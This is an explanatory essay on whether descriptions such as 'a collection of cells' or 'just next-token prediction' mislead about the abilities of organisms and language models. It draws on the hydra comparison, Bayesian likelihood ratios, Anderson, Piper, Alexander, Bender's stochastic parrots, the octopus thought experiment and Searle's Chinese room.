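# Whether Low-Level Descriptions Mislead About Intelligence in Large Organisms and Neural Networks

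## The hydra comparison and the terms it needs

The hydra comparison concerns how much a description of something's parts can show about what it can do. A hydra is a freshwater relative of the jellyfish, with a tube-shaped body about a centimetre long at full stretch and a ring of tentacles round its mouth. It has roughly 100,000 cells and no brain, while a human has tens of trillions of cells. The description "a collection of cells following the laws of chemistry" is true of both, so nobody could work out from it that humans can do mathematics and hydras cannot.

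People mostly bring up the comparison in disputes over large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Critics often say that these systems "just predict the next word", and people use the comparison to answer those critics who conclude from this that the systems cannot reason or cannot do some particular task.

The hydra version has no known author, and the argument circulates in several forms. The blog post *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026) describes the reader as "just" carbon, oxygen and hydrogen obeying physics. A contributor to the Humanist Discussion Group, an online discussion list, compares looking for comprehension in a model's internal numbers to looking for it in single brain cells. The forum post *against llm reductionism* quotes an evolutionary version from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who argued that evolution programmed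 animals only to survive and reproduce, yet complex and beautiful things came of it.

### The argument in steps

1. "A collection of cells following the laws of chemistry" is an accurate description of a hydra.
2. It is an equally accurate description of a human being.
3. Human beings can do mathematics. Hydras cannot.
4. So the description fits something that has the ability and something that lacks it.
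5. A description that fits both cannot, taken alone, show that a thing lacks the ability.
6. "It predicts the next word" and "it multiplies matrices" likewise fit a great range of neural networks, from small ones that can do very little to large ones that can do far more.
7. So the low-level description of a large network may be perfectly accurate, and its accuracy still does not show what the network cannot do.

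The first five steps are hard to dispute. Anyone who infers "it cannot do mathematics" from "it is a collection of cells" needs the general premise that no collection of cells can do mathematics, and one human being refutes that premise. The point also holds for weaker, probabilistic inferences. Let A stand for having the ability and D for fitting the description. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(not-A | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | not-A)] × [P(A) / P(not-A)]

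If every candidate fits the description, with or without the ability, then P(D | A) and P(D | not-A) both equal 1. The first bracket is then 1, so learning D doesn't change the odds. Under the same formula, a low-level description is evidence against the ability only if it fits things without the ability more often than things with it.

The argument therefore depends mostly on step 6, a factual claim about networks. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 are an early example that supports it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report of a discussion among researchers, describes the two models as "functionally similar". GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and learned from 570 gigabytes. GPT-2 could do some tasks it had not been specifically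 trained for, and GPT-3 could also learn new tasks from examples in its input.

The gap has since widened a great deal. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, published in The Argument in 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper described asking Claude to find an old GPT-2 model and install it on her laptop, which it did within five minutes. In another window, Claude was editing the code of a video game for her, and it traced a crash from a screenshot of the error message. Claude and GPT-2 both produce text one piece at a time, but comparing them is less clean than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, because Claude has also had kinds of training that GPT-2 never had.

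For some abilities, step 3 has no equally good counterpart in networks. Nobody doubts that people do mathematics, and anyone can test whether a model fixes a crash. But there is no undisputed example of a network that understands or is conscious, so the comparison cannot refute a sceptic who holds that no next-word predictor understands anything. It shows only that the sceptic must argue for that general premise. A description's failure to rule out an ability also does not show that a network has it. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) includes the opposite mistake among its six, treating successful token prediction as human intelligence.

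### Levels of description, reduction and emergence

A level of description is a vocabulary for describing a system. A doctor can describe the same patient in terms of molecules, cells, organs or beliefs, and all four descriptions can be true at once. Higher levels leave out detail that is often unnecessary for the purpose at hand. *Wet Bags of Atoms* gives the example of the Earth's orbit, which an astronomer can calculate from the position and velocity of the planet's centre of mass without knowing where any of its atoms are.

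Reduction means explaining or deriving facts about a whole from facts about its parts and their arrangement. For example, physiologists have explained that a muscle shortens because fibres inside it slide past one another in response to electrical signals from the nerves. The statement "it is a collection of cells" is not yet a reduction, because it names the parts without describing their arrangement or explaining any fact about the whole.

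Emergence is the appearance in a whole of properties or regularities that its parts lack. For example, a person can do long division, though no single neuron can. Emergence is weak if the large-scale facts follow from the small-scale ones, and strong if they do not follow even in principle. *Wet Bags of Atoms* uses the physicist Sean Carroll's account of weak emergence, in which the higher-level theory is compatible with the lower-level one and in principle derivable from it. The hydra comparison does not require strong emergence, because its reasoning works even if every fact about a human being follows from chemistry.

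The word "emergence" also explains very little by itself. The computer scientist Hillis (1988) complained that the idea gives no guidance on how to build a thinking machine and no insight into why it would work. Machine learning researchers use the word even more narrowly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) quotes the usual definition, under which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

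### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes text and returns a probability for every item that might come next.

The items are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 received as three tokens, "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and then transforms the lists repeatedly, largely by multiplying them with tables of parameters (matrices). In a step called self-attention, the model updates the numbers for one token using information from other tokens in the text. This is how a model can connect the word "it" with the noun it refers to several words earlier.

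Low-level details can help explain particular failures. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", and *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) traces the trouble to tokens. A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, which the paper compares to a limit of perception. Saying only that the model "multiplies matrices" would not explain this failure.

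Training begins with pre-training on next-token prediction. The forum post *next token prediction is a misleading term* works through the sentence "The cat sat on the mat". A program cuts it into pairs: "The" with the answer "cat", "The cat" with the answer "sat", and so on. The model gives its probabilities for each pair, and the program measures the error. That measure is the loss. In its standard form, for a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N, it is

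L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where the sum runs over all positions t. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 at that position (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. The program then works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower the loss, and makes that change. By the post's account this happens tens of trillions of times.

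To generate text, a program runs the finished model on the text so far, picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

A model at this stage, which engineers call a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into her copy of GPT-2, it continued with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. GPT-2 is a weak model, as she acknowledges, so some of the nonsense comes from its small size. But when asked to answer in iambic pentameter, it also failed, treating the instruction as more text to continue.

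Developers therefore train the model further. In instruction tuning, they train it to carry out instructions that appear in the text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences, which developers use to teach a model to be helpful and to refuse some requests. They may also come from checking whether the model's answer is correct, as in mathematics, after it has worked through the problem at length.

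### Three kinds of low-level description

People who say that something is "just" its parts may mean any of three descriptions, and each can be uninformative for a different reason.

A class description is a low-level statement true of every member of a large class, such as "it is made of cells" in biology or "it multiplies matrices" in AI. Such a description fails because it does not distinguish one member from another. Pioneer Works' *Myth of the Genetic Blueprint* describes an extreme case. A researcher shreds several hydras and mixes the cells, which then join up into a single animal. "A collection of cells" describes both the loose heap and the animal. Sceptics about AI also use class descriptions. IBM's *A Microsoft researcher sent some goats on a mission* (2026) reports that Adrian de Wynter built a neural network inside the video game Age of Empires II from logic gates in which goats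 carry the signals. A goat on grass stands for 0 and a goat on a bridge for 1. De Wynter wanted to show how silly words like "cooperation" sound when applied to such a thing. Modern AI systems are also built on logic gates, so the presence of logic gates cannot settle what either they or the goat network can do.

A complete micro-description is a full record of every part and its state. For an animal, it would cover every molecule, and for a network, all the parameters and all the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs. The full record of a human would look nothing like that of a hydra, so step 4 of the hydra argument does not apply to complete micro-descriptions. But such a record is hard to use. Reading GPT-3's parameters at one per second would take a person about 5,500 years, and at the end they still would not know what most of the parameters were for.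 *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* (If Anyone Builds It), a web supplement to a book on AI risk, makes this point about current systems, saying that engineers know the mechanics of the computers but that in many places nobody knows what the activations mean.

A training-objective description states what a process optimised a system to do. Examples are "it predicts the next token" for AI and Altman's "survive and reproduce" for organisms. Such descriptions leave out how a system achieves its objective, which is where abilities differ. Hydras survive by paralysing water fleas, while humans survive by farming, among other things. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, imagine two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but that does not explain why the baseball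 model is good on 1970s pitchers and bad on whisking eggs.

A model can also do well at its objective without being good at what people care about. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people were worse at guessing the next token than a version of GPT-2 with only 117 million parameters, even after an hour or two of practice. The same people could write more coherent text than GPT-2. According to the paper, this is because the model has to estimate every plausible continuation, while a writer needs only a single good one.

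"Next-token prediction" is an awkward case because it has two meanings. It can mean the pre-training objective, which is an incomplete account of any model that has gone through reinforcement learning. It can also mean that the model outputs one token after another, which is a class description that fits both the GPT-2 on Piper's laptop and the Claude that installed it. Piper denies that today's chatbots are simply next-token predictors. A reader replied under her article that all of them are, at every stage of production, because later training only shifts the probabilities. Piper is right under the first meaning and the reader is right under the second. They also disagree about how much later training contributes, which agreeing on a meaning would not settle. Piper credits it with almost all of the intelligent behaviour, while the reader holds that almost all of the information was already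 in the base model, and neither offers a measurement.

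## The case that "just cells" and "just next-token prediction" mislead

People who object to "just cells" and "just next-token prediction" mostly accept that large systems consist of simple parts obeying simple rules, but they disagree with what others infer from this. The physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known case for their view decades before language models existed.

### Anderson's argument from physics

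In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) responded to colleagues who thought that only the search for basic laws counted as fundamental science. He fully accepted reductionism and believed that minds and bodies obey the same basic laws as everything else. But he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could work out the rest of the world from them.

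His first example is ammonia, a molecule shaped like a pyramid, with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The nitrogen can slip through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out, and this happens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips a tenth as often. Chemists had not observed flipping at a measurable rate in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips. The same laws apply to all four molecules, but someone who had studied only ammonia would wrongly expect sugar to flip too.

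Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, is a harder case. By Anderson's account, physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had all the laws they needed. They already knew about the effect, so they did not have to predict it.

Some properties have no clear meaning for a few particles. Three or ten particles do not have a definite shape, but a large atomic nucleus can be shaped roughly like a football or a plate. Physicists realised this by imagining how a large body of that shape would behave, rather than by calculating it from the laws of physics. Anderson thought the same happens at every step from physics through chemistry and biology to the social sciences, so each science needs its own concepts. "Psychology is not applied biology," he wrote, "nor is biology applied chemistry." He also complained about molecular biologists who wanted to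 reduce everything about human beings to "only" chemistry, the same use of the word that the hydra comparison attacks.

Anderson's argument has limits. Physicists eventually explained superconductivity, so the example shows how little people can work out in advance, not that the laws leave anything out. *Fifty years of 'More is different'*, a 2022 article in which eight scientists describe emergent phenomena in their own fields, summarises Anderson as holding that we cannot infer chemistry from physics. That wording leaves open whether the obstacle lies in us or in nature. Anderson also warned that there may be no useful parallel between his simple physical cases and truly complex biological ones, except that taking a system apart is generally far easier than building it up from its laws. His argument also applies to optimistic predictions. If nobody can work out the whole from the laws of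 the parts, nobody can promise from those laws that a bigger network will be able to reason.

### What is wrong with "just"

Stephen Turner applies Anderson's essay to the dismissals of AI that he sees on social media. In *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think*, he calls the description of a person as a collection of atoms accurate but "entirely useless". He adds that a brain "just" passes signals across the gaps between nerve cells. "Entirely useless" is too strong, because knowing that a body is mostly water helps to explain why it freezes. But the description is useless for finding out what the person can do, since it would also fit a bag of soup. Turner also writes that capabilities emerge from next-token prediction, a claim that needs evidence about particular models.

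In 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Piper, responding in The Argument, calls such statements "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false word for word but still give readers the wrong picture. She also thinks this one is partly false, because developers train today's chatbots well beyond next-token prediction. As evidence, she notes that a chatbot will write deliberately surprising text on request, which she argues it couldn't do if it could only produce the likeliest word. She concludes that prediction is an ability the model has, and can also use in reverse, rather than what the model is.

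This example is weaker than it looks, because surprising text is the likely continuation of a request for surprising text, so a good enough predictor would produce it too. Piper suggests instead calling chatbots machines for interpreting text and finding the response that their creators will most approve of. This is more accurate about the training, but it still describes the training objective and leaves out how the model finds the response.

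The blogger Scott Alexander published *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, after reading the comments on Piper's article. He grants that the models are next-token predictors but argues that describing them this way confuses levels of optimisation.

By his account, several processes shaped the human brain, one inside another. Evolution selected genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome cannot hold everything a person needs to know, such as their native language or their mother's face, so evolution produced brains that learn. According to a theory called predictive coding, a brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will deliver next and adjusting itself when it is wrong. The person ends up with knowledge of the world, such as that tigers pounce, and with nerve circuits that store and use it. AI companies likewise chose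 learning over writing every rule by hand. Training on next-token prediction then adjusts a network until it contains machinery that predicts well.

A brain or neural network need not work like the process that shaped it. A person doing a sum carries the one without thinking about reproduction, although evolution selected their ancestors for it, and without predicting the teacher's next word, although that may be partly how they learned to add. A monk can swear an oath of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for having children. Alexander argues that a network shaped by next-token prediction likewise need not work by looking up which word usually follows which, and he cites a study of how Claude decides where to break a line of text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) replies more briefly that complicated instrumental objectives can arise from simpler ones.

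Alexander admits that his comparison with evolution is slightly off. In the corrected version, evolution corresponds to the companies, which want profit, and next-token prediction to the brain's prediction of sensory input. He keeps the evolution version because it is easier to teach. The corrected version depends on predictive coding, a theory about the brain that may be wrong or incomplete, but the example of the monk does not depend on it. Neither version shows how good a network's machinery is, since selection for survival and reproduction produced hydras as well as mathematicians.

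The 2023 forum post that quotes Altman on evolution makes a similar point with a thought experiment in which 100,000 chimpanzees are each raised in isolation. Experimenters show them unfinished texts from the internet and breed only from the 1% who are best at guessing the next word, repeating this for a trillion years. At first the chimpanzees guess at random. Then a mutation makes some of them choose "the" and "a" more often, and it spreads. Later chimpanzees complete "the Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Eventually, understanding some mathematics helps, because some of the texts contain it. The post's author calls the metaphor faulty, since breeding and network training are different processes, and leaves open how far real models will get.

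According to the same post, people who say "just" often mean something more specific, such as that a model only recites what it has memorised, can't handle unfamiliar problems or can't plan. Someone who says "It is just predicting tokens" suggests all of these claims without committing to any. Researchers can test each claim, and it may be true of one model and false of another.

Piper's objection depends partly on how companies currently train their products, so it would be much weaker if a company released an untuned base model. Alexander's would still apply, because he objects to what people infer from the description, not to the description itself.

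### The redescription fallacy

The philosophers Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system cannot have some capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms that do not mention the capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. They add that the inference is valid if the critic also shows that no system of that kind could have the capacity, however its parts were organised.

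Older language programs called n-gram models provide an example that meets this condition. An n-gram model predicts a word from the few words just before it, using counts of what followed those words in its data. Suppose the text so far is "The keys that the man left on the table" and the model uses only the last two words. Its input is then "the table", which does not indicate that the next word should be "are" and not "is". This low-level description establishes an inability because it includes a limit on the information the program can use, while "it predicts the next word" includes no such limit.

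Some critics argue that modern language models cannot capture the structure of language. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) sets out their reasoning: Noam Chomsky and others established from 1957 onwards that the statistics of word strings cannot capture this structure, and modern models, like the older ones, are statistical models trained on word strings. The paper replies that modern models can go beyond those statistics, and it compares the argument to citing the Wright brothers' early flights to show that jets can't cross the Atlantic. It also considers facts that critics list about the models, including that they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data, and comments, "Everything in that description can be true, and the conclusion can still be false."

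Millière and Buckner think that a model's design, training objective, size and training data often don't settle what it can do, so they look to experiments on trained models. They don't think that good behaviour is enough either, and they illustrate this with Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. A large team spends years writing a sensible reply to everything that anyone might say to the machine, which then only has to look up the right one. It converses like an adult, but most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent. Because language models can memorise much of their training data, Millière and Buckner propose first assuming that a model is a Blockhead and then asking whether the evidence refutes this, which they believe it does.

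### Debunking arguments

A more careful critic may accept that a model's behaviour looks like reasoning but offer a non-mental explanation for it. Grzankowski and colleagues, in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this a debunking argument. They argue that a non-mental explanation makes a mental one unnecessary only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental one is better.

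Many debunking arguments fail the first test. When a man reaches for a glass of water, a physiologist can explain the movement by the activity of his nerve cells, but most people would still say that he reached because he was thirsty. Anyone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning must either say the same about nerve cells, as a few philosophers do, or explain the difference. The training objective doesn't rule out reasoning either. Next-token prediction on a broad collection of text includes many different tasks. Completing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logical one. Training on such tasks doesn't guarantee that a model learns to reason, but it leaves the possibility open.

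On the second test, simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, so it isn't enough for critics to claim, as they usually do, that theirs is simpler because it leaves out beliefs and other mental states. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally hides an object, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. A model that answers correctly because it can keep track of what other people believe should also pass versions with a new story, while a model that matched the wording to something familiar should fail many of them. "It predicts tokens" is consistent with both results. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to explaining human behaviour as matter in motion, which fits whatever people do but doesn't help predict it.

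Another kind of debunking argument is that a model's history rules out a mental explanation. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), for example, argued that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it because the training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict their writing or learning from their ratings. The critic has to show that this does not happen, which is hard.

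People who make this case accept that debunking can succeed in some cases, such as reports of experience. Human writing is full of descriptions of pain, so if a model trained on it produces the sentence "I am in pain", the training plausibly explains the sentence completely, whether or not the model feels anything. Logical reasoning seems different, because a model can't reliably solve unfamiliar logic problems without some procedure that gets the logic right. The same fact about training can therefore remove much of the evidence for consciousness while leaving the evidence for reasoning mostly intact.

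### The same sentence against different comparisons

Under Bayes' rule, whether a description is informative depends on the comparison group. Suppose someone picks an animal at random from 10 humans and 90 hydras. The odds that it can learn a language are 1 to 9. Finding out that it is made of cells doesn't change those odds, because all 100 animals are. The likelihood ratio (the probability that an animal fits the description if it has the ability, divided by the probability that it fits if it lacks the ability) is 1.

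Now suppose that the group also contains 900 rocks. The odds that a member can learn a language start at 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. All 10 members that can learn a language are made of cells, but only 90 of the 990 that can't are, because the rest are rocks. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ (90/990) = 11, which raises the odds to 11 to 99, or 1 to 9. Knowing that something is made of cells therefore raises the chance that it can learn a language from 1% to 10%, whereas it made no difference when the group contained only animals.

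The table repeats the calculation for computer programs. The ability is tracing a crash in a video game to its cause, as Claude did for Piper, and the description is "trained to predict tokens". The lookup tables are ordinary ones that hold a limited number of prepared answers. The last row adds 90 human programmers, all of whom can trace the crash. All the group sizes are invented.

| Group | Probability of fitting the description, with the ability | Probability of fitting it, without the ability | Likelihood ratio | Odds before | Odds after |
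|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of Claude, 90 of GPT-2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 |
| The same, with 900 lookup tables | 1 | 1/11 | 11 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9 |
| The same, with 90 programmers and no lookup tables | 1/10 | 1 | 1/10 | 10 to 9 | 1 to 9 |

The odds always end at 1 to 9 because the description rules out everything that isn't a language model, which leaves the 10 copies of Claude and the 90 of GPT-2. Whether this raises or lowers the odds of the ability depends on what the description ruled out.

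The last row may explain why "it just predicts the next word" can feel like a discovery. Someone who half believed a chatbot was a person learns something from that sentence, and should become less confident about what the chatbot can do. But people who argue about chatbots already know that chatbots are language models, so they learn nothing new from it.

Piper's reading, "trained only to predict tokens", gives a different result because it is true of GPT-2 and false of Claude. Nothing in the first row that fits this description can trace the crash, so within that group the description would be enough to show that a system can't. "Just next-token prediction" is therefore informative there only on a reading that makes it false of Claude. In practice, there are also base models much larger than GPT-2, and some of them can do things that GPT-2 can't, so even "trained only to predict tokens"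 is weaker evidence of inability than it is in that group.

### Are tuned models still next-token predictors?

The reader who told Piper that language models are just next-token predictors has good support for the claim about mechanism. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, extends it to models connected to tools that let them search a database, read the result and decide what to do next, because each call to the model still consists of next-token prediction. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) likewise treats lengthy reasoning before an answer as an advanced use of token completion.

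This barely weakens the wider argument, which requires only that strong and weak models share the description. If all language models share it, as the reader insists, the likelihood ratio among them is exactly 1, and the objection strengthens the case against drawing conclusions from the phrase.

Lin accepts that "just autocomplete" describes something real about language models, but objects when people treat it as a complete description. He sees signs of this view in academic publishers' rules. The Association for Psychological Science, for example, warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks this warning encourages people to see the models as mere text generators. He would prefer them to ask which tools the system had and how someone checked its output against the original sources. His criticism is slightly unfair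 to the Association, which claims only, and correctly, that models can produce such content. But an editor would learn more about a particular manuscript by asking Lin's questions.

The rest of the reader's comment is better evidence about what the models can do. The reader had asked Claude to add a major feature to a software project, caught several bugs in the result, spent a long time tracking down others, and judged the effort break-even at best. The reader also asked where the flood of new software is if AI is so good at writing it. One person's bad experience is weak evidence, and so is Piper's good one, but both concern what a model did when given a task.

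Researchers can do this systematically by changing a question slightly and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "That boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models of the time kept giving that answer even when the story was changed so that the mother had died. This is a reason to doubt that they had reasoned about the family at all, but it isn't conclusive, because people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's.

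### Does the argument protect a pocket calculator?

A pocket calculator is "just" transistors switching on and off, and so are the computers that run Claude. The argument seems to prove too much, because if that description is no evidence that Claude lacks understanding, it is also no evidence against the claim that a calculator understands arithmetic.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models' answers change with experimental conditions, defends its measurements with an even simpler example. A thermostat's response to temperature is real and measurable, even though the thermostat is "just" a strip of two metals that obeys physical law. The study explicitly claims a reaction, not cognition. The same argument would be a poor defence of cognition, because it applies equally well to the thermostat.

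But the hydra argument rules out only one bad inference about the calculator, and there are better reasons to think that a calculator doesn't understand arithmetic. It performs a fixed set of operations and can't notice when a sum makes no sense, such as one in which a shopper pays for minus three apples. Its designers also know the circuit and can trace how it produces each answer. None of these facts is true of every machine that contains transistors, so they can count against the calculator without counting against other machines. The objection would succeed only if the argument made it more likely that the calculator understands arithmetic, and a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't. Someone who thinks the odds are a million to one against that should still think so after hearing the argument.

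The same holds for language models. As a reader of Alexander's post commented at Astral Codex Ten, models might never become intelligent or conscious, but "it's just a next token predictor" is not a factor in deciding that. Alexander goes further, writing that the thought processes of both humans and AIs look like "good, normal thinking". His argument about levels shows only that prediction could have produced such processes, and finding out whether it did requires evidence about particular networks.

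Many people find it natural to say that a chatbot believes or wants something. Grzankowski and colleagues think this gives some support for attributing beliefs and desires to models, if "belief" means only an internal state with the right content and effects. They accept that further evidence could overturn such attributions, as it would for someone taken in by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. They are much more cautious about consciousness, and they do not treat the failure of debunking arguments as proof that models have minds.

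## The case that the low-level description is the informative one

People who insist on the low-level description are usually comparing a model with a person, not a strong model with a weak one. Readers of a fluent paragraph ordinarily assume that somebody meant it, and these people say "it predicts the next word" to warn against that assumption. Some also use the description to predict particular mistakes, and a few use it to argue that there are limits on what any such model will ever do.

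### What "stochastic parrot" meant

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about other problems, such as prejudice in text collected from the web and datasets too large to document. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage about why readers find machine-made text meaningful. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

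This argument draws on a view from linguistics. A language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings, but listeners also have to work out what the speaker was trying to convey, given what both of them know. Readers do the same with authors they have never met, so they will also do it with text that has no author, and supply the meaning themselves. The paper's example is GPT-3's continuation of a list of questions about a Russian mercenary group. The model gave the group's leader, Dmitry Utkin, a detailed career that reads as though somebody had looked it up, but it included a seat in parliament that the real Utkin never held.

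In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that the phrase "stochastic parrot" is better understood through the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, than through the bird, which undoubtedly has some kind of inner life. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the phrase never implied that a model copies its training text word for word.

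She also recalled that she and her co-authors had felt their argument was vulnerable, because in late 2020 most language models were components of larger systems. In speech recognition, for example, one program produces several possible transcripts of a recording and a language model picks the most likely one. The information in the transcript comes from the person who spoke. When a model writes by itself, there is no such person, and nobody is accountable for whether the text is true. This part of Bender's argument does not depend on how good the models are.

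Bender goes further when she says that if a likely next word also happens to be true, "that's by chance". She is right that the pre-training objective rewards imitating text, not truth as such. But it doesn't follow that true answers come at random. A thermometer doesn't try to be accurate, yet its readings aren't accurate by chance. Later training on problems with checkable answers also rewards correct results directly.

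In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) compares chatbots with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program. ELIZA followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing, and he was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender accepts that modern models are more complex but holds that they, too, only manipulate linguistic form.

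The comparison with ELIZA is a good reason to distrust the impression of a mind that comes from chatting, but a much weaker reason to distrust the results of a test that ELIZA would fail. For example, when Piper asked Claude to find the cause of a crash in her game, the result didn't depend on how she felt about the conversation.

Bender proposes that what people call "reasoning" in such tests may be a mismatch between what the system does, which is to output likely next words, and how the testers interpret it. She regards claims about the system's capabilities as unsupported without a theory of how it beats chance. That standard is too strict, since doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how it worked. Her call for severe tests is better justified, because a model can score well on a weak test for reasons other than the ability being tested.

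### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The claim that models have no access to meaning rests on an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU*, by Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, such as "Please close the window", and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to bring about or convey, such as getting a window closed. M contains the correct pairs of expressions and intents. Intents concern something outside language, so a model's training text includes members of E but none of I. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn which expressions go with which intents.

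Their illustration is a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk. Then the other person invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it, and asks how it worked and how she might improve it. The octopus has never connected the word "coconut" with any object, so it can't try the instructions out, and can only send the kind of praise that similar messages have received before. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give her a useful answer.

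Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, replies that this no longer describes the systems people use. Leading models now learn from images paired with text and from whether their code passes a set of tests. Bender and Koller allowed that a learner with access to such tests for Java programs would have partial "grounding", a connection between the words and something outside them. Gyges concludes that by this standard modern models do have access to meaning. This goes slightly too far, because Bender and Koller wrote only that meaning could "conceivably be learned" from such data. Whether a particular model has learned it remains open, though their argument can no longer show that it hasn't.

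Gyges also points to models trained only on text. A version of GPT-4 that had supposedly seen no images was asked to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, then placing the laptop on them as a flat surface for the bottle. Models can also explain how to build a catapult, but this is weaker evidence than the egg answer because they could more easily have copied it from the many people who have written about catapults.

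Gyges also objects that the definition of meaning already contains the conclusion, so no observation could count against it. This is in tension with the claim that observation has refuted the argument, but the two objections address different readings of "the octopus doesn't grasp meaning." If the sentence predicts that the octopus will fail when asked for practical help, it was testable, and models have done far better than it implied. If it would remain true of an octopus that gave perfect advice, it follows from how Bender and Koller define meaning. Some other theories hold that patterns of use make up at least part of a word's meaning, and text contains many such patterns.

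Much of what people write about is itself made of words. A lawyer who interprets a statute is writing about other text, and Gyges points out that nobody learns group theory by physically handling symmetries. The gap between form and meaning is widest for names of physical objects, such as "coconut", and much narrower for legal terms such as "habeas corpus".

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that handling symbols isn't the same as understanding them, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle matches the shapes against the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.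 A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room. If anything there understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and paper, just as a person, not a neuron, does long division. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and walk out of the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply respond that he would be carrying out a second set of mental processes that his English-speaking self knew nothing about, and that asking him in English whether he understands Chinese would get an answer only from that self.

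Searle accepted that wholes can have properties their parts lack, so his argument is not a simple mistake about parts and wholes, though it can look like one. He compared consciousness to the liquidity of water, which no single molecule has, and he thought that brains produce understanding although individual neurons have none. He objected to programs in particular because he held that rules for handling symbols cannot, by themselves, give those symbols a meaning, just as a computer simulation of a storm does not produce real rain.

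The hydra comparison doesn't answer that objection, because hydras and humans are both made of living cells and neither is a program. It does show that "the room doesn't understand" doesn't follow from "the man doesn't understand". But the systems reply shows only that the whole might understand, not that it does.

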